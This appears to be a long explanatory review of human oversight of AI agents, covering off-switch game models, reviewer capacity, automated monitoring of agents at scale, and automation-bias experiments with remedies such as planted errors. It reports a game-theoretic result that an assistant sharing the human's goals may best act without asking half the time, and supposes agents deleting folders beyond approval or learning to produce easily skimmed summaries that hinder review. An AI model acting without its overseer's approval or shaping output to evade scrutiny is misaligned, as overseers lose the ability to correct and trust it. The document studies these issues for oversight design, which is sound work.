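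Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model would have led it to obey each one, taken alone. With a standard method of estimation, a sound model would nearly always lead the robot to obey. If the robot's model often would not, it is probably missing features, and the robot should go on obeying. They conclude that designers should aim in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

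### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant about the action, which is rarely true of people reviewing advanced systems. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared goal and the rational human but lets each player see only part of the situation.

In one example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. Running new code is worth −5 on version 1.0, because it crashes the computer, and +5 on version 2.0.

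If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it yields +2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. She then knows from a request that the code is new, and she refuses only when it would crash her computer. This raises the average to 1.75, so the best policy is to bypass her half the time, even though she is rational and the assistant shares her goals.

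Garber and colleagues prove that the system can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the system knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. The second result raises a concern about plans to control very capable systems by human review, because such a system might read all the documents, messages and sensor data available to its reviewer. It would then need another reason to consult the reviewer, such as the chance that its own goals or reasoning are faulty, a possibility this model rules out.

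Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the human can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, under the best policy the assistant waits for only one of the two types of code. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but a regulator who counted approval requests would see less oversight. Letting the assistant send her a short message can have the same effect.

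*Human Control* (2023) sets out four conditions that together guarantee a system in the CIRL framework won't keep running when a vigilant person would shut it down. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Another is that the system has all the information from her observations. The programmer's agent fails this condition if it has no information about the promise to the client.

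The value of a request also depends on how the person interprets it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking over many steps, and the system uses its rewards to learn when asking is worthwhile. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds a penalty for asking and lets the system and the person each know things the other doesn't. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item at high speed from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and the stack will fall, but the supervisor can't see this from the floor.

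The supervisor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a grab like this is hazardous. A safe grab is worth 430 to her and a hazardous one −840, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would approve it. The robot gains nothing from a request that she will approve anyway, and asking lowers the payoff by 100, so it doesn't ask and the stack falls. The accident wouldn't happen if both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she would then stop the robot whenever it asked.

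Tong's robot has no option to drop the plan by itself, which would be the obvious remedy. Still, the example applies to the programmer's fortieth approval box. When an agent asks about everything, the fact that it asks gives her no information, so she has to find the danger from the contents of the box alone.

### What a second check adds

A person is often the second check on an action, after an automated monitor or another reviewer. Suppose each check misses 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of faults (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that neither check can detect a certain class of faults, which makes up 5 per cent of the total. If each check still misses 10 per cent overall, it must miss about 5.3 per cent of the remaining faults. If those other misses are independent, both checks miss 5 per cent plus 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3 per cent of all faults.

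Every check in both pairs catches 90 per cent of faults, yet one pair lets through more than five times as many as the other. Adding more checks of the same kind barely helps the worse pair, because they cannot bring the share of missed faults below 5 per cent. Replacing one of its checks with a far weaker but independent one would help more. If the new check misses half of all faults, independently of the remaining check, the pair misses 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

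A second check can also block more good work. Suppose the firm in the earlier example hires a second careful reviewer and lets either of them refuse. If their errors are independent, the share of good actions that go ahead falls from 95 to about 90 per cent, but with one bad action in ten, the value still rises from 6.55 to 7.32. If the two always make the same mistakes, the value stays at 6.55 even though the firm is paying for a second reviewer.

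Comparing the verdicts of two checks doesn't easily establish that they are independent. Checks with the same blind spot agree on every case it covers, so a high rate of agreement may reflect reliability or shared error. Someone has to test both checks on known faults to tell which. The checks also stop being independent if the second reviewer anchors on the first verdict.

### How human-AI teams perform in experiments

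Experiments on people working with AI roughly measure what human judgement adds. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on systems that predate today's generative AI. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

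On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision.

One experiment in their collection shows the split with the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy across different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent alone and people scored 55 per cent. When people saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, they scored 69 per cent, four points below the AI alone. At classifying images of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task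 are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. In the terms of the off-switch game, these people's decisions track the value of the action more closely.

The same team has since updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers as of late October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (by 0.35). The second figure is less certain because it is based on only 171 results, from experiments that also tested the AI alone. It shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

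AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for the update. To check this work, the team had a model from a different developer re-examine 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions made from abstracts and 83 per cent of those made from full texts, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results. The team also checked samples by hand, but describes this as a sanity check. It notes that models from different families may still make similar errors, so both models could have missed the same mistakes.

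These results are a reason to doubt that adding a person to a stronger system will improve its decisions, though averages over ordinary tasks are weak evidence about rare, serious failures. The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but that comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

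## How much of an AI system's work people can review

The off-switch calculations assume that the human has time to consider every action. In practice, agents can easily produce more than a reviewer can read in a working day. A person or an automated system selects a share of the cases for her to review. Each takes a few minutes, and some need an answer sooner than any person could give one.

Suppose a firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. A reviewer who spends two minutes and forty seconds on each action can review 180 in eight hours, and she catches 60 per cent of the harmful ones she reviews. If the firm picks her 180 at random, they include an average of 0.09 harmful actions a day, so she catches one about every 18 days, during which the agents take about 90 harmful actions. The firm would need 56 reviewers to review every action, and they would still miss an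 average of two of the five harmful actions each day.

If the agents had to wait for approval, the queue would grow by 9,820 actions a day, so the firm would have to slow its agents to 180 actions a day or exempt most actions from review.

An automated filter could rank the actions and send her the 180 most suspicious. If those include 4 of the 5 harmful ones, she would catch 2.4 a day on average, four fifths of what 56 reviewers would catch without the filter. The table also covers a weaker filter and a better reviewer.

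| Arrangement | Harmful actions seen per day | Caught at 60% | Caught at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random sample | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| One reviewer, filter that finds 1 in 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| One reviewer, filter that finds 4 in 5 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 56 reviewers, everything | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The result now depends mainly on the filter. A much better reviewer catches 50% more harmful actions in any row, while replacing the random sample with the good filter multiplies the number caught by 44. In the earlier formula, the filter largely determines *r*, the share of harmful actions that reach a reviewer in time. If the filter went from finding four in five harmful actions to finding one in five, the reviewer might not notice. She would still have 180 cases to read, and she could take the drop in harmful ones as a sign that the AI was taking fewer harmful actions.

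### A company that doubled its output

Software companies already have a queue of work waiting for human review. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague usually reads it before it goes into the product. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It estimates AI's effect on output by comparing each developer's work before and after they adopted the tools. Its figures on review are company-wide trends, which can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes over the same months.

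By April 2026 the volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them was only 1.5 times as high, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Reviewers' capacity for careful review seemed roughly fixed, since the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

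The percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests was also growing. If the share with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total tripled, the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers took up much of the work, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9 per cent more comments. But careful review remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026.

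The available measures don't show the increase in bad code that a simple collapse of review would predict. The share of pull requests that the company accepted stayed roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps the reviews that people stopped doing had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught the same errors. The damage may also take longer to appear, since the share of undone changes is a poor guide to security incidents and to code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

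The flat rates are less reassuring about rare, serious harm. If five in every 10,000 changes were harmful and reviewers missed all of them, the share of changes that the company later undid would rise by at most 0.05 percentage points.

The Decoder reports that human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic. It relates this to Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If review takes a fifth of the time needed for a change, even instant programming makes the whole process at most five times faster. Stricter rules about who may review can tighten the limit. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, notes that Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, which sends the growing volume of changes to a smaller group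 of reviewers.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic published figures on its own agents in September 2026. During August, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached people.

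Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. The two figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people see roughly one in every one to two million of them. The reviewer in the worked example saw 180 actions in 10,000.

At her pace, 50 cases would take little more than two hours. Serious cases surely take longer, but human reading time probably doesn't limit this arrangement. How well it works depends almost entirely on which 50 cases the automated stages select.

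Anthropic evaluates its monitoring by coverage, delay and how often cases are escalated for closer review, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). None of these measures the share of harmful actions that the monitors miss. The company says that individual agents rarely misbehave. A low blocking rate fits that claim, but it would also fit a monitor that misses many harmful actions. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, and these evaluators could test the monitors independently. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also want regular measurements of whether oversight is keeping pace as AI research speeds up.

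### From approving to watching

Many people deal with the volume of an AI agent's actions by no longer approving each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asks permission for each action by default, but users can choose to have every action approved automatically. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with 750.

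Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic infers that as people gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users were preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input, and people who reach 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

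Watching an AI system work is a safeguard only while someone is present. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

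The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users then don't have to watch constantly, but they rely on the agent to recognise when it is unsure. Anthropic adds that software is a favourable case because people can test it before release, so the change may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

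### Decisions with a deadline

Hiring more reviewers increases the number of cases an organisation can examine, but it doesn't help with a decision that must be made in ten seconds when a person needs two minutes. The Straits Times describes AI shortening the military "kill chain" (the sequence from finding a target to attacking it) from hours to minutes or even seconds, while greatly increasing the number of potential targets. The people who make the final decision then have more cases and less time for each.

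The danger of such deadlines is well documented and older than modern AI. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and nobody resolved the contradiction in time.

Accounts differ on how people review targets that AI suggests. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that officers in the Gaza war sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.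 In both accounts, a person approved the target.

People also disagree about how much of the haste is necessary. A crew can't delay its response to an approaching missile, so the realistic choice may be between an automatic defence and none. But commanders planning an attack on a building can often wait, although they may lose a target that moves. If a reviewer who must approve the attack ("in the loop") is slow, the commanders may miss an opportunity, but if a reviewer who can only step in to stop it ("on the loop") is slow, the attack may kill people in the wrong building.

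### Choosing the decisions that matter

Anthropic thinks people needn't review everything an AI system does, provided they review the few decisions that matter. It opposes rules that would make people approve every action, which it thinks would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the limits on how much people can review support its position.

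Its data suggest that those decisions might be few. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the example firm's reviewer would have to read only 80 of its 10,000 actions, which would take her half a day. But at Anthropic's own scale of a billion decisions a month, the same rate would leave 8 million, enough to occupy about 2,100 reviewers working at her pace.

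The reply also requires someone to recognise an important decision before the agent acts on it. Irreversibility is a useful sign, but the agent may misjudge whether an action is reversible. For example, an agent that wrongly believes an "old-backup" folder holds only duplicates will treat deleting it as reversible. Anthropic's classifications came from a model that looked at actions one at a time, so they could miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

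The chosen action must then wait for the person's answer, or stay reversible until it comes. Mitchell and colleagues propose building "strategic points of friction" into an agent's work, where it must pause for the overseer. At each pause, the overseer needs enough time to understand what led up to it. If that takes 20 minutes, the example reviewer can handle 24 decisions a day, and the firm needs four people for its 80 irreversible actions. The reviewer must also stay attentive, which approval fatigue makes harder.

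He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review and to monitor which code people no longer read. Testing whether a filter selects the right actions for review is hard. In the worked example, the good filter leaves one harmful action a day among the 9,820 that the reviewer never sees. If she spent 20 of her 180 daily checks on a random sample of those, she would catch a harmful action about every 820 days. The firm would learn more by planting known harmful actions and counting how many reach her, though this tests the filter only against the kinds of harm it thought to plant.

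## How reviewers stop checking, and what keeps them attentive

The example firm's reviewer caught 60 per cent of the harmful actions she read, from her first case of the day to her last, but few people are that consistent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry.

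Reviewers can approve requests carelessly for different reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Complacency is a failure to look for that evidence because the machine has been reliable so far. Approval fatigue comes from a long series of harmless requests, and it can affect even someone who doesn't trust the machine.

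Any of these failures could lead the programmer to approve deleting "old-backup" by mistake. With automation bias, she opens the folder, sees invoices she can't find anywhere else, and still believes the agent's claim that they are duplicates. If she is complacent, she never opens the folder, because the agent has been right all week. If forty requests have worn her out, she clicks "approve" without noticing which folder would be deleted. Showing her fewer requests might prevent the fatigue, but it wouldn't make her trust what she saw in the folder over the agent's explanation.

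*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A person on the loop is especially prone to errors of omission, because an agent won't flag a problem it hasn't detected.

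### How checking declines

Reviewers' attention often starts to decline after a run of correct outputs. A programmer who has reviewed thirty-nine harmless requests expects the fortieth to be harmless, and she is probably right. But the run is weak evidence against rare dangers. If one request in 200 were harmful, she would have an 82 per cent chance of seeing thirty-nine harmless ones in a row (0.995³⁹).

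Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone who is trying. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. A firm that improves its agent so that it makes fewer errors should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of them, even if the same people work the same hours.

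A reviewer who has stopped searching for errors tends to anchor on the machine's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI system's output. They changed ratings for mixed reasons, sometimes because the output showed them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. In those cases the output may have reassured them without making them look again.

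AI advice may also discourage people from admitting they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This is bad for oversight because a reviewer who doesn't know should pass the case to someone who does.

Language models write fluent, confident prose. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that fluency adds to automation bias but found no study that had tested this directly.

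Eventually approval becomes routine, and some users stop approving actions one by one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do, for example because it named only a script.

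Routine approvals can mislead developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a system trained on such approvals may learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers' inattention would then make the next version of the system harder to review.

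### What people do with wrong advice

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), from the Wharton School, reports the most detailed recent experiments. It defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own judgement, and distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem.

The participants answered questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. In the first study, 359 people answered seven such questions, and 238 of them could consult an AI chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

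People opened the chat for a little over half the questions. When the chat gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80 per cent of the time. The table compares this study with the third study, in which some of the 450 participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right. The accuracy figures cover all questions, including those for which people didn't open the chat.

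| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong advice followed, if consulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the AI's influence, because the AI's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves. Even without AI, more than half the answers in the first study were wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence that the advice did harm. If the advice affected only the questions for which people opened the chat, it lowered their accuracy on those by about 27 percentage points. Following a wrong answer also doesn't prove that someone failed to think, since they may have considered it and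 found it convincing.

Rewards and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected, from 20 to 42 per cent. But they also made people much better at answering without AI. Compared with that higher baseline, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 19 points, against 12 for the group without rewards or feedback. The baselines are rough because each participant answered only one question without AI. Still, people given rewards and feedback made fewer errors overall, though wrong advice continued to mislead them. The study also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the chatbot was unreliable.

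Time pressure did harm mostly by lowering accuracy in general. In the second study, with 485 participants, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72 per cent) as without it (75 per cent). Across the studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking or did well on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

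Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first study their average confidence was 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those working alone, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether she has checked properly. The chatbot in this study also had no long record of success, which suggests that people can defer to a machine without one.

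*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

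Doctors given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 20). If all the harm fell on the three faulty cases, the loss on each was about 28 points. The main outcomes were scores, so they don't show how often doctors followed a particular wrong recommendation. The trial also didn't include untrained doctors, so the training may have helped without being enough.

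KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the announcement of a talk on this research, describes the comparison group as unassisted. According to the trial's abstract, that group also had AI recommendations, all of them correct. The 14 points therefore measure the harm from errors in the advice, and don't show that the doctors would have done better with no AI.

An older experiment shows the effect of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each looked. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a grade for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

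When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 20 per cent correctly, moderately experienced ones 25 per cent, and even the very experienced only 46 per cent. The AI was simulated and was wrong 12 times in 40. A real product might be wrong less often, but going by Wolfe's results, rarer errors could be even easier to miss.

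Some reviewers defer to AI less than others. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists classified images and relied much more on their own judgment than on the AI. The dermatologists were specialists in the task, which fits the mammography result and suggests that a firm should worry most about reviewers working slightly outside their field.

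### Why an explanation often fails to help

Explanations of a system's answer may not help reviewers find its mistakes, because they usually come from the same system and may repeat a mistake in a more persuasive form. Mitchell and colleagues add that users rarely study the details. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify.

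*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. If reading the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, they skip it and accept the AI's answer. An explanation can reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem from scratch.

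Explanations sometimes help reviewers. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compares several formats of AI advice for radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy by 12.2 per cent over working without AI, and by 7.2 per cent over seeing the AI's diagnosis with no explanation. A list of possible diagnoses helped less than step-by-step reasoning. This may be because a radiologist can compare each step with the image, which gives her something to check besides the quality of the argument.

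The programmer's approval box could work the same way. Now she has to take the agent's word that "the contents duplicate files elsewhere." A list of the files with the location of each supposed copy would let her check two or three locations and find that the copies don't exist.

### Remedies and what they cost

Reviewers can prevent anchoring by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether this order matters in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Some saw a diagnosis from a customised GPT-4 at the start. The others wrote their own diagnosis first, then received the AI's analysis with a comparison of the two, and could revise their answers.

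The doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 per cent on average, and those who wrote their own answers first scored 82, not a significant difference. Both groups beat the 75 per cent that doctors scored with conventional resources. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored close to 90 per cent, so writing first may have anchored some doctors to their own weaker answers. The trial shows how much writing first can lower scores when the AI is usually right, but not how much it helps when the AI is wrong, because the researchers didn't plant errors.

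Writing first also took 9 per cent longer on average, or 15 per cent longer once the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions. Only the second difference was statistically significant. If each review took longer by the same proportions, the example firm's reviewer would get through about 157 to 165 actions a day instead of 180.

The transcripts also suggest that the doctor's answer influenced the model, even though it had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering that answer. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should keep the reviewer and the machine from seeing each other's judgements.

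Reviewers who must give reasons for a decision have a motive to look for evidence, and may notice that they have none. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, though they don't measure the effect. Dratsch told Medical Xpress (2023) that holding users accountable for their own decisions could reduce automation bias. In an experiment published in 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance in a simulated flying task made fewer automation-bias errors.

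Writing out reasons takes reviewers time, and a tired reviewer can paste in the agent's own explanation. Written reasons are probably more useful for a few irreversible actions than for every request.

In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by having them decide first or wait for the suggestion. In their experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction may discard the one that works best. The benefit was also greater for people who already enjoyed effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

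A warning can direct effort to doubtful cases instead of slowing every decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half the doctors were also told the model's accuracy on a standard test and saw a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

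That is one of the few measured benefits of a remedy against faulty AI advice, but the interval is wide and the trial can't show which cue produced the benefit. The traffic light is also only as reliable as the models behind it. If they make the same mistake as the first model, the reviewer sees a green light beside a wrong answer and may check less than she would with no light.

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to make fewer requests, by asking the reviewer to approve a whole plan or a finished batch of work instead of each command. This saves attention and lets her see how the steps fit together, which matters because steps that are harmless individually can cause harm together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that prompts for plans and file edits give the most information, while the most common prompts in actual products show a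 raw command on a single line.

When approvals are batched, one careless click approves everything in the batch. The agent may also depart from the plan a reviewer approved, and a finished batch may not show everything the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A reviewer who reads only the code changes would not see that the agent had also deleted a folder. Larger approvals are therefore safer when the agent can't do anything irreversible before the review.

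Breaks and rotation counter tiredness. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and the volunteers missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented the decline. European Union rules normally limit airport screeners to viewing X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes without them.

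If the example firm adopted that pattern, each reviewer would spend a third of the day away from the queue, and the firm would need 84 people instead of 56 to read everything. Reviewers could do other work for some of that time. But rest can't prevent anchoring. Shaw and Nave's participants answered only a handful of questions, so fatigue is unlikely to explain why they followed wrong advice.

### Measuring attention

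An organisation can look for signs that its reviewers have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews become shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether reviewers disagree with the agent less often, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to track but ambiguous. Reviewers may disagree less because the agent has improved, or work faster because they have learned where to look.

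Asking people how much they trust the system also isn't enough to show whether they will reject its incorrect recommendations. In the study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust, on average, in the incorrect recommendations than in the correct ones, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

Planted errors give a more direct measure. Airports use software called threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags the bag, the software shows that the threat was artificial. If not, it reports and records the miss. A firm could similarly plant bad requests among an agent's real ones, provided that approving a planted request, such as a deletion, has no effect.

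Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors. Her estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 46 to 72 per cent. If she catches 24 of 50 the next month, her attention may have declined or she may have been unlucky. If she catches 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. At five planted errors a day, reaching 200 takes 40 working days and less than 3 per cent of her reading time.

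The firm must also measure how often she rejects legitimate requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) includes this measure in its experiment on approval screens, in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Two of the four screens show the same facts in different arrangements, so a difference in decisions between them would show the effect of layout alone.

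Planted errors may improve attention as well as measure it. The example reviewer, reading a random sample, would see a real harmful action about once in 11 days. With five planted ones a day, she has a reason to keep looking. She also gets prompt feedback, which was part of what helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong advice. In later work on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses when targets became rare again. But the measured rate applies to a reviewer who sees planted errors every day. If the firm stops planting them, her real rate may fall, and the firm will have no way to detect the drop.

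Reviewers who know about the test may also concentrate harder during a week when they expect it. They may learn what planted errors look like, especially if one person writes them all, and get good at finding them while missing real ones. They may mistake a real danger for another test and report it without urgency. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes such as performance reviews. If reviewers' pay depends on their scores, they have more reason to study the test than the agent.

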